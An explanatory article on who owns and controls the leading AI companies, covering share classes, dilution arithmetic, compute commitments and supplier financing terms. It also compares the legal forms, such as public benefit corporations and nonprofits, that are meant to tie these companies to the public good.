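# Private ownership of advanced AI: why it is hard to arrange for the common good, and which arrangements might work

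## What does owning an AI company give its owners, and who owns the leading ones?

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models, as does xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX. Governments buy from these companies and regulate them to some extent but do not run them. Each company's managers answer to a board, which mostly answers to whoever holds the voting shares. If AI becomes nearly as valuable as investors are betting, much depends on who those shareholders are and what their shares entitle them to, which varies a lot between companies.

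### Votes, profits and access

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than manage the business themselves. The board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and chooses whether to pay out profits or reinvest them. *Control rights* are the power to decide what a company does, mainly by electing and removing its directors. *Cash-flow rights* are the claim on a company's profits, and on the proceeds if somebody buys it. The simplest kind of share carries both rights in equal proportion, so someone who owns 5% of the company casts 5% of the votes and receives 5% of any payout.

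An owner's share of the votes can differ from their share of the profits, because a company can issue several *share classes*, which are types of share with different mixes of votes and claims on profit. Suppose a company called Tern has 1,000 shares. Its two founders together hold 100 Class B shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 900 Class A shares with one vote each. Every share has the same claim on profits, so when Tern pays out $1 million, the founders collect $100,000 and the outsiders $900,000. But the founders cast 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%, enough to elect every director even if all the outsiders object.

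Tern now sells 250 new shares to pay for a data center. Existing shareholders who buy none of them end up owning a smaller percentage of the company, which is called *dilution*. The founders' claim on profits drops from 10% to 8%. Their share of the votes depends on which class Tern sells. If the new shares are Class A, the founders cast 1,000 of 2,150 votes, or 46.5%, and the outsiders can vote them out. If Tern creates a Class C with no votes, the founders stay at 52.6%, and Tern could go on selling Class C for years without the founders losing their majority. Dilution doesn't have to make anyone poorer, since 8% of a company with a data center may be worth more than 10% of a company without one. But shareholders who want to keep the same percentage have to buy some of the new shares each time the company sells more.

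Companies often do this on a large scale when they "go public", meaning they first sell shares on a stock exchange, where anyone with the money can buy them. A public company is still privately owned. Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Of the 980 million shares on offer, Anthropic issued about 956 million, and existing holders sold the other 24 million. Only the newly issued shares diluted anyone, since the others just changed hands. The banks running the sale then took up an option on more new shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion, about 8% of the company, by the close two days later (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold new stock privately to business partners at the same price. After these sales, someone who had held 1% of Anthropic and bought nothing owned roughly 0.9%.

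The new public shareholders mostly bought a claim on Anthropic's profits. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, its prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public), each Class A share has one vote, but a single share belonging to the founders has 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Class N shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners, have a full claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

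This arrangement is now fairly common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one share class, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. So buyers who accepted weaker voting rights have not, on average, had poor returns. Founder control may not have caused the good returns, though, since the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on keeping the votes.

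Access to the technology, meaning who may use the models, how early, at what price and for what, is a separate matter and comes mostly from contracts rather than shares. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of Anthropic but have no general votes, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Yet both have a much closer relationship with the company than other shareholders do. They rent it chips and sell Claude to their own cloud customers, keeping a fee. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. Through this business, Amazon and Google see some of Anthropic's prices and terms while also selling rival models. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into deals of this kind when she chaired the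 US Federal Trade Commission, has described the result as "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators worried about.

Suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on the financing they offer and what happens if it misses rent payments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reviews these terms and cautions that their existence does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. That seems right, but the terms still mean that a list of shareholders does not fully show who has influence. The contracts also depend on the board, because the people who sign them for Anthropic work for the board. Whoever elects the directors indirectly decides which models the company releases and who can use them.

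### How people gain from AI without owning much of it

Most people will never hold a noticeable stake in any of these companies, but they can still gain from them, and the largest gains may have nothing to do with shares. Someone who pays $20 a month for a tool that saves her $200 worth of work is $180 better off, and none of that goes to shareholders. How much of it she keeps depends on competition. A company with no serious rival could charge her $190 and pass almost the whole benefit to its owners. The people who control such a company can therefore partly limit what the public gains from lower prices and better products.

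AI companies also pass on money through wages, which are generous but reach few people. Meta's median employee received $388,200 in total pay for 2025, according to the company's annual proxy statement to shareholders (Meta, 2026). Such companies usually pay employees partly in shares, which makes them owners too, though often with limited rights. Alphabet's stock awards, for example, turn into Class C shares, which have no vote (*2026 Proxy Statement*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, takes a salary of $1 and no new share awards, so he gains through the shares he already has. AI's effect on the wages of people who work elsewhere is a much bigger question, which share ownership does not settle.

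Shareholders also receive the profits, as payouts or through a rising share price. Lichtenberg estimates that Amazon and Google have made a paper gain of roughly $260 billion on the about $51 billion they put into Anthropic. Some of that eventually reaches ordinary savers whose pension funds hold Amazon or Alphabet stock, in proportion to their holdings, but most people hold little or none. Governments tax profits, wages and investment gains, and can spend the revenue on people who own no shares.

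Finally, owners can give their gains away. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, ended 2025 with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or one dollar for every four thousand it held. These figures come from just after a restructuring in October 2025, and the grants will probably grow. Still, a charity's shares benefit others only when it sells some, or collects a payout, and spends the money. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price, into a fund for public benefit, but nearly all the benefit from these commitments is still to come.

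From here on, *collective benefit* means gains that reach people who hold no large stake in an AI company, by any of these channels. Examples include a cheaper medical test, a tax-funded school, and a few dollars in a pension. A founder's fortune does not count unless the founder gives it away. The definition covers what people receive, not how much say they have. A population could gain financially from AI while having no influence over what the companies do with it, and people who agree about the money can still disagree about whether that would be acceptable.

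### Who owns the leading companies

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose who controls them, so the figures for four of the five are fairly reliable. The Alphabet and Meta figures below come from two shareholder proposals that draw on these disclosures, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* and PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. PRI, the Principles for Responsible Investment, is a network of large investors that posts such proposals. The SpaceX voting figures come from the share counts in its quarterly report, SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), and the rule in its prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), that a Class B share has ten votes and a Class A share one. OpenAI's percentages rest on announcements and reports because it has not gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 and then postponed it until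 2027.

| Company | Claim on profits | Control | Date and basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft 23.3%; OpenAI Foundation 22.5%; employees and other investors 54.2% | The Foundation appoints all the directors and can remove them | 2026; reported figures, no public prospectus |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%; Google 13.4%; seven co-founders, about 1.8% each; the rest with employees, other investors and the public | Founders jointly 50.1% of the general vote; a separate trust elects a majority of the board; Amazon and Google no general vote | November 2026; Lichtenberg and Zinner, from the final prospectus; founders' percentage calculated from share counts |
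| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, less than 11% | Page and Brin, 52% of votes | 2026; PRI |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, roughly 13% | Zuckerberg, 61% of votes | 2026; PRI |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Class B shares, 39% of all shares | Class B shares, 87% of votes; Musk can elect the whole board | October 15, 2026; calculated from SpaceX's share counts |

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, as at Tern, one or two founders hold a majority of the votes but a minority of the shares. Other shareholders can object but can't outvote them. At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, a proposal to end the two-class share structure got 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast his 61% against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favor, and the proposal still failed.

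The OpenAI row shows how dilution affects a charity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% and Microsoft 27%. By the later 2026 figures, both stakes had shrunk by just under 14% of their original size, as one would expect if OpenAI issued new shares to others and neither holder sold any. The Foundation kept its full power to appoint directors, which does not depend on the size of its stake. Its claim on future profits shrank in proportion to its stake, in exchange for a claim on a company with more money to spend.

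In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology columnist and investor Siegler (2026) finds it odd that people talk so little about how much of OpenAI and Anthropic now belongs to the older technology giants. He thinks the giants have avoided controlling stakes only because control would "raise red flags". He may be right, but the table is equally consistent with founders having needed the money but refused to sell voting rights. The stakes could also change, because Amazon also holds notes, which are loans it can exchange for Anthropic shares under certain conditions. Exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

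A stake in most of these companies also includes substantial businesses other than AI. *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla* (Williams, 2026) reports a third-quarter profit of $4.4 billion and credits the company's growth to both AI and its Starlink satellite internet business. Investors who want a stake in xAI must also invest in Starlink, and those who want a stake in Google DeepMind must also invest in Google's search business. If SpaceX and Tesla merge, a stake in xAI will also include Tesla's car business.

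### Three demands on the same shares

Investors want a return that justifies paying for the data centers. Founders want enough votes that no investor can overrule them about how to build the technology and when to release it. Many people, including some founders, want the shares to serve the public, either by paying out to everyone or by giving someone a veto. Each aim is reasonable, but all three draw on the same fixed totals of profits and votes.

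If Tern had created 200 shares and given them to a public fund before selling any new shares, the fund would have received a sixth of the profits. The outside investors' claim would have fallen from 90% to 75%. They would then pay less for Tern's shares in the next sale, so Tern would have to issue more of them to build the same data center, which would dilute the fund. If the fund's shares were Class A, the founders would have only 47.6% of the votes and lose their majority. If the shares had no votes, the founders would keep their majority, but the fund couldn't stop them from abandoning the public purpose that led them to set it up. However Tern writes the rules for a new share class, the fund's profits and any control it gets must come from other shareholders.

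## Why does the cost of building AI make shared ownership hard?

Tern, the imaginary company above, sold shares once to pay for one data center. Real AI companies need many data centers and have to commit the money years before they know how many customers they will have. No charity is rich enough to pay for this, so most of the money comes from investors who want shares in return. Anyone who holds a stake on the public's behalf then has to keep buying shares or accept a shrinking percentage of the company.

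### Ordering computers years ahead

AI companies need *compute*, the computing power of huge numbers of specialized chips, to train models and run them for customers. Chip factories and data centers take years to plan and build, and the builders want firm orders before they start. A company that orders too little can rent chips at short notice, but it pays more. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue rose to $17.0 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company blamed a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its longer contracts.

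Ordering too much computing capacity is also risky. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2025 was roughly double its revenue. A year later the bill was only 55% of revenue, because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance. If revenue stalled, those costs would not fall. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic owes these bills for years, while its customers can leave at any time.

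Anthropic has signed purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion, about half the total, before the end of 2030. Some of the contracts are much easier to leave than others. The table draws on Zinner's account and on Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

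| Supplier | Anthropic's spending | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After an unfixed breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
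| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three amounts whether or not it uses the computers. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts another $213.8 billion in less binding deals, which either depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or give one side a right to end them. Anthropic's true obligation is therefore well below $900 billion, though still far more than it has ever earned.

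OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures are rougher. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This total uses the contracts' face value, including upper limits that OpenAI may never reach.

### Why the money comes from selling shares

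In principle a company could pay for all this out of revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in the next 12 months, even before staff and other costs. Its revenue is growing quickly, so the gap may close, but suppliers wanted signed contracts long before anyone could know whether it would.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that by the time of its October filing Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. The cash probably works as a guarantee, which would explain why Anthropic sold so many shares but spent so little of the money. A supplier who builds a data center for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay in a bad year, and a large bank balance is the simplest proof.

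Anthropic can also borrow, and it does borrow some money, mostly with help from its suppliers. But lenders must be paid interest on schedule however the business is doing, which makes large debts dangerous for a company whose revenue can swing as much as Anthropic's. Shareholders have no such claim, so the company doesn't have to pay them anything if it does badly.

A nonprofit can't offer that bargain, because it has no owners and therefore no shares, and the law forbids it to pay its surplus to the people who control it. It can ask for donations, charge for its services or borrow. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and ran into this problem within a few years. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. Investors have since put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window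 has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

Donations on that scale are hard to imagine. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States. Even if the Foundation could sell everything it had at the end of 2025 for its full value of $167 billion, the proceeds would cover less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute contracts. Such a sale would also collapse the price, because the Foundation's holding consists of OpenAI shares and rights to more of them.

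### What each sale does to a stake

Suppose someone holds *k* of a company's *N* shares, so that their stake is *s* = *k*/*N*. The company issues *M* new shares, and the holder buys none. The new shares make up a fraction *d* = *M*/(*N* + *M*) of the enlarged total. The holder still has *k* shares, but now out of *N* + *M*, and *k*/(*N* + *M*) works out to

new stake = *s*(1 − *d*).

For Tern's sale, *d* was 250/1,250, or 0.2, so the founders' stake fell from 10% to 8%. All shares have the same price at the moment of sale, so *d* also equals the money raised divided by the company's value just after the sale. This formula is useful for private companies, which tend to announce the money raised and the valuation but not the number of shares.

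The OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to a TechCrunch report cited by anintent. That makes *d* 14.3%, so the formula gives a fall to 22.3% for the Foundation and from 27% to 23.1% for Microsoft. The reported figures for later in 2026 are 22.5% and 23.3%, and rounding in the starting percentages is enough to explain the difference. OpenAI has not confirmed the newer figures, and some accounts, including *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), still give the old ones. The old figures could still be right only if both holders had bought their proportional share of the March sale or received shares some other way.

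The Foundation would have needed $31.7 billion to buy its full portion, 26% of $122 billion. That is more than 700 times what it gave away in 2025. Nearly all its wealth was in OpenAI, so it would have had to sell some of its existing OpenAI shares to pay for the new ones.

The Foundation's stake was worth about $190 billion both before the sale, when it held 26% of a $730 billion company, and afterwards, when it held 22.3% of an $852 billion company. Selling new shares at a fair price always leaves the value of existing stakes unchanged. But the Foundation gave up a share of later growth. If OpenAI is one day worth $10 trillion, the missing 3.7 percentage points will be worth about $370 billion. This isn't a straightforward loss, because OpenAI might never reach $10 trillion without the computers that the March sale paid for. Still, "the public owns a quarter of OpenAI" described the Foundation's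 stake only at one point in time.

The effect builds up, because each sale multiplies the stake by another (1 − *d*). After five sales of 10% each, a holder who buys no new shares keeps 59% of the original percentage, so a 26% stake becomes 15.4%. A company can promise to protect one holder by issuing it free shares at every sale, but then everyone else gives up more. Say a public fund has a guaranteed 20% and new investors want 10%. The other shareholders go from 80% to 70%, so they lose an eighth of their stake instead of a tenth. They will want a lower price in return, if they agree at all. The Foundation's rights to further shares, which EconoTimes valued at $26.8 billion, could likewise restore some of its percentage by reducing the other shareholders' percentages.

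A company that sells shares at a lower valuation also has to issue more of them to raise the same money. OpenAI has recently cut the valuation it seeks from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If it raised $100 billion at that valuation, with the new money included, *d* would be 8% and the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.5% to 20.7%. At $2 trillion, the stake would fall only to 21.4%.

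OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing until at least 2027 doesn't protect the Foundation's stake from dilution, because private share sales dilute it just as much as public ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited safety, telling *Fortune* in September that it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that the company was under no pressure to do so. Shortly before, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI's makers were being irresponsible. Garfinkle takes the safety worries seriously but wonders whether executives find it easier to talk about the apocalypse than about present concerns. Altman could wait only because private investors were still willing to fund the company.

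### The largest share sale on record

By contrast, Anthropic's November 2026 IPO was the largest ever, and its shares sold above the price range the company had first suggested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*. Including the banks' extra shares, the public paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. In a private sale alongside the IPO, seven technology companies paid another $26.0 billion at the same price. Anthropic named them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC Partners.

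After fees, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, the biggest in history. That would cover roughly 20 months of its commitments at the first year's pace. Adding the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September brings the total to about $249 billion, or 28% of its total commitments. To pay the rest, the company needs several more years of fast growth, more share sales or both.

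It was also the second large sale in six months. In May, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which makes *d* 6.7%. Someone who owned 1% of the company before the May sale and bought no shares in either sale owned about 0.86% by late November, not counting the effect of any shares Anthropic issued for other reasons. Founders and employees are unlikely to complain, because the share price rose. But a public fund that had received a fixed number of shares in the spring would have lost about a seventh of its percentage.

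All seven private buyers make chips or memory or sell computing capacity, and five of them were already supplying Anthropic, directly or through partners. Nearly half of their $26 billion came from earlier commitments. Google's $10 billion was part of $20 billion in further financing that it had promised, as Zinner explains, and AMD's $2.5 billion counts toward a $5 billion commitment that depended on the delivery of its chips. By taking the money early, Anthropic avoided the conditions attached to it. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix had also invested in the May sale, which included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier.

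Suppliers can gain more than other investors from buying shares in an AI company, because the investment can help keep a large customer in business. Google paid $10 billion for new shares in Anthropic, which will pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033. Google may therefore profit even if the shares do badly. A public fund would get only the return on the shares, so suppliers can afford to outbid it.

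### Influence without votes

The suppliers' new shares are all Class N, which carry no general vote. The suppliers' influence comes instead from the conditions on their money. Google's remaining offer of $10 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses the targets. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity.

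Suppose Anthropic's directors hold back a new model for six months of safety tests, and sales fall below target. Google is then entitled to delay its money. Nobody at Google needs to vote on the model or even have an opinion about it, but the directors know before they decide that caution could lose them $10 billion of financing. This isn't much of a threat at the moment, because Anthropic has usually beaten the targets, had drawn none of the money by June 30, and has a great deal of cash. It would matter in a slump, when the directors would also find it hardest to resist.

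Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash, and at 9% a debt that grows this way doubles in just under eight years. Forkast describes a deal in which a separate company borrows money to buy Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders rely on Broadcom's credit, not Anthropic's.

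Amazon has a smaller source of leverage over Anthropic in $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest suppliers, may own at most 12% and 14.99% of it, respectively. But these limits give Anthropic little protection, because each supplier can waive its own, and Amazon's stake after the IPO was 14.6%.

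SpaceX may have the most direct power over Anthropic. It trains models that compete with Claude, and it also rents computers to Anthropic for a fee that should reach about $3.1 billion a month. From early 2027, it can end those contracts on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors warns that this could happen before the replacement capacity is ready. SpaceX has a strong reason not to end the contracts, because it would lose a very good customer, but Anthropic is still in the uncomfortable position of depending on a rival's goodwill.

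Other shareholders can't fully judge these terms. Anthropic published the contracts with its prospectus but blacked out large parts of them, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. US rules allow this for confidential details that a company considers immaterial. If a government bought a majority of the votes and wanted Anthropic to slow down, the company would still owe the payments under these contracts, and AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable. The government could elect new directors, but they would face most of the same bills and need much the same revenue.

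### Do investors avoid unusual structures?

The legal scholar Gad Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that structures meant to protect the public can drive away the money and people a company needs. In what he calls *aligned structuring*, a company divides its votes and profits so that the public interest comes before profit. He thinks policymakers should want this only if it changes what companies do and doesn't destroy the value it is supposed to protect, and he doubts that the best-known examples meet either condition.

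Weiss compares an aligned structure with an ordinary startup, where founders and investors share control. This lets people with different appetites for risk trust each other with large sums. Investors and early employees can make a fortune if the company succeeds, and without that chance many would invest elsewhere or take a job at a big technology company. Every investor's lawyer also already knows the legal form. An aligned structure weakens each of these advantages, and Weiss concludes that the costs are "too high for most AI startups to bear". If he is right, companies that try to serve the public will tend to run short of money and lose to companies that don't.

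But OpenAI and Anthropic, his two main examples, have raised more than almost any other companies in history. By late November 2026, investors had put over $430 billion into the two of them. Before Anthropic's IPO, PitchBook, a research firm that analyzes private companies, treated Anthropic's governance as one factor in the price of its shares. It scored that governance 8.0 and said the score could end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5 once the company disclosed the details (PitchBook, 2026). So analysts saw some risk in the structure, but not enough to keep buyers away. Buyers in the public offering paid $93.5 billion for shares in a company where outsiders with no financial stake choose most of the board. This is the best evidence that investors will accept such a structure, because those buyers weren't trying to sell Anthropic chips.

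This is weaker evidence against Weiss than it might seem, because his claim is about most startups, and two successes can't show what happened to founders who proposed something similar and were turned down. Much of the money also came from suppliers, and Weiss himself argues that big technology companies often invest for strategic reasons and care less about the return. Nor do we know how much the same companies would have raised with an ordinary structure. Anthropic's sale implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, but the figures are not evidence that its governance caused the gap.

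Investors may also have paid the IPO price because they don't expect the structure to cost them anything. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety, to make it sound like a normal business. If buyers believed the prospectus, the IPO shows only that they accept a public mission when it doesn't conflict with profit. The share price might fall sharply the first time the board gave up, say, $20 billion of revenue on principle.

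Whether investors will accept weak voting rights and whether they will accept limited profits are probably separate questions. Investors have often bought shares with weak voting rights, at Meta and Alphabet as well as at Anthropic, and seem to want little compensation for it. They have much less experience with limited profits. Anthropic's shares have no profit cap, and OpenAI dropped its cap in the October 2025 restructuring, before it raised the $122 billion. OpenAI may have raised roughly $60 billion while the cap was in place, which is a huge amount for a startup but about a twelfth of what it has now promised to spend on compute. There is even less evidence on whether engineers would work for a company with capped shares, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hire successfully while paying staff partly in uncapped ones.

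## What can a company's legal form guarantee?

Suppose Tern's founders have raised their money and now want to require whoever runs the company, even after they leave, to weigh the public's interest against the investors'. They could write this requirement into the company's *legal form*, the type of organization it registers as with a US state. The form determines whom the directors must serve and who can sue them if they don't. Most large American companies register in Delaware, so the rules below are mostly Delaware's.

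### Four forms compared

Most startups are *ordinary corporations*. Their directors owe legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. On the usual reading of Delaware law, directors may serve other people's interests only as a means of making shareholders richer in the long run.

A *limited liability company* (LLC) runs on a contract among its owners, called members. The contract can expand, reduce or remove the managers' duties, so it could require managers to put safety ahead of the members' profits. OpenAI's for-profit arm used to be an LLC.

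A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit corporation that names a public purpose in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in October 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports.

The directors of a charitable *nonprofit* owe their duties to the charity's purpose.

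| | Ordinary corporation | LLC | PBC | Charitable nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom directors must serve | Shareholders | Whomever the members' contract names | Shareholders, the people the company affects and its stated purpose, in balance | The charity's purpose |
| Who can sue them | Any shareholder | Members, if the contract leaves them a claim | For failing to balance, only shareholders with a large enough holding | Usually only other directors and the state attorney general |
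| Can it sell shares? | Yes | It sells membership interests, which many investors avoid | Yes | No |
| How its purpose can change | The board proposes, and a majority of the votes approves | However the contract provides | The board proposes, and a majority of the votes approves | Usually the board decides, but the attorney general can object in court |

An LLC gives founders the most freedom on paper, but few startups choose it. Weiss cites an estimate that 5.8% of US startups formed as LLCs between late 2013 and 2020. Tax is a large part of the reason. By default, an LLC's profits count as its members' own income, which can create tax paperwork for the tax-exempt institutions that invest through venture capital funds. An LLC's contract can include a safety clause, but members who want more profit can delete it if they have enough votes to amend the contract.

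### A business without owners

A nonprofit can't pay its surplus to the people who control it, a rule known as the *non-distribution constraint*. It can still make money, and it can pay its director a fair salary and its bank the interest on a loan, but it must put whatever is left back into its mission (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*). The rule helps donors trust charities. Someone who gives money for famine relief can't easily check whether the food arrived, and she would worry more if the directors could keep whatever they didn't spend.

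The constraint bars directors from taking the surplus, but it doesn't make them spend it soon or well. Directors can try to get around it, for example by overpaying themselves or by having the nonprofit buy supplies from a company they own. A nonprofit has no shareholders to catch them at this, and its board usually picks its own successors. The people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue.

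So the job falls to the *attorney general*, the state's chief legal officer, who can sue directors for misusing a charity's assets and oppose a reorganization that would divert them. In April 2025, an open letter called *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. According to Weiss, three Nobel laureates signed it. OpenAI restructured that October, but its nonprofit kept control. Elon Musk, an early funder of the nonprofit, sued OpenAI himself, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

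Attorneys general are an odd choice to guard a mission that concerns all of humanity, because they answer to one state's voters, have many other charities to watch, and can decide not to act. Still, they have a legal power over OpenAI that they lack over most AI companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, which no charity controls. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so an attorney general can challenge its directors over how they choose the directors of the business.

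### What Delaware asks of a PBC

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance three things, without specifying their relative weights: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in its charter. That benefit can be almost any good effect on people other than shareholders, including artistic, medical and scientific effects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could cite that purpose equally well to justify releasing a powerful medical model early or holding it back.

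If a dispute reaches court, directors pass the test as long as their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't normally count as an interest, so a director with $1 billion of the company's stock can vote for the more profitable option and still be disinterested. A company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a disinterested director's failure to balance properly doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the company can excuse the director from paying damages for it.

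Few people can bring such a case. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, a shareholder with any number of shares can sue on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook. To enforce a PBC's duty to balance, shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% would cost about $17 billion, which largely limits the right to the Foundation, Microsoft and groups of other large holders.

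The rule is much looser for companies listed on a stock exchange, where $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2% of the company. At Anthropic's IPO price, that is about 24,000 shares. Before the listing, shareholders would have needed a combined stake worth about $19 billion at the May valuation, so going public made it nearly ten thousand times cheaper to qualify. A well-funded campaign group could now buy enough shares to qualify. To sue on the company's behalf, it would have to own the shares before the decision it objected to, and it would still have to pass the lenient test above.

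The public has no such right, because under the statute directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a company's product can still sue for the injury under ordinary law, but can't ask a court to hold the company to its purpose. Delaware has had PBCs since 2013, and Weiss notes that no suit to enforce the balance has been reported there.

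Directors must also report on the public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. The board picks the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. A charter can require publication or an outside certificate, but the law requires neither. Willison (2026) notes that nonprofits have to file public documents with the US tax authority every year, while Anthropic does not face the same requirement.

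Leaving the form has become easier. Before 2020, a Delaware company needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC or stop being one. An amendment that year cut this to a majority, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020). It also removed dissenting shareholders' special right to demand cash for their shares at a price set by a court. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) says this right had often deterred companies from converting. The change may well have encouraged more companies to become PBCs. Veeva Systems, a software company that was already listed, did so the next year.

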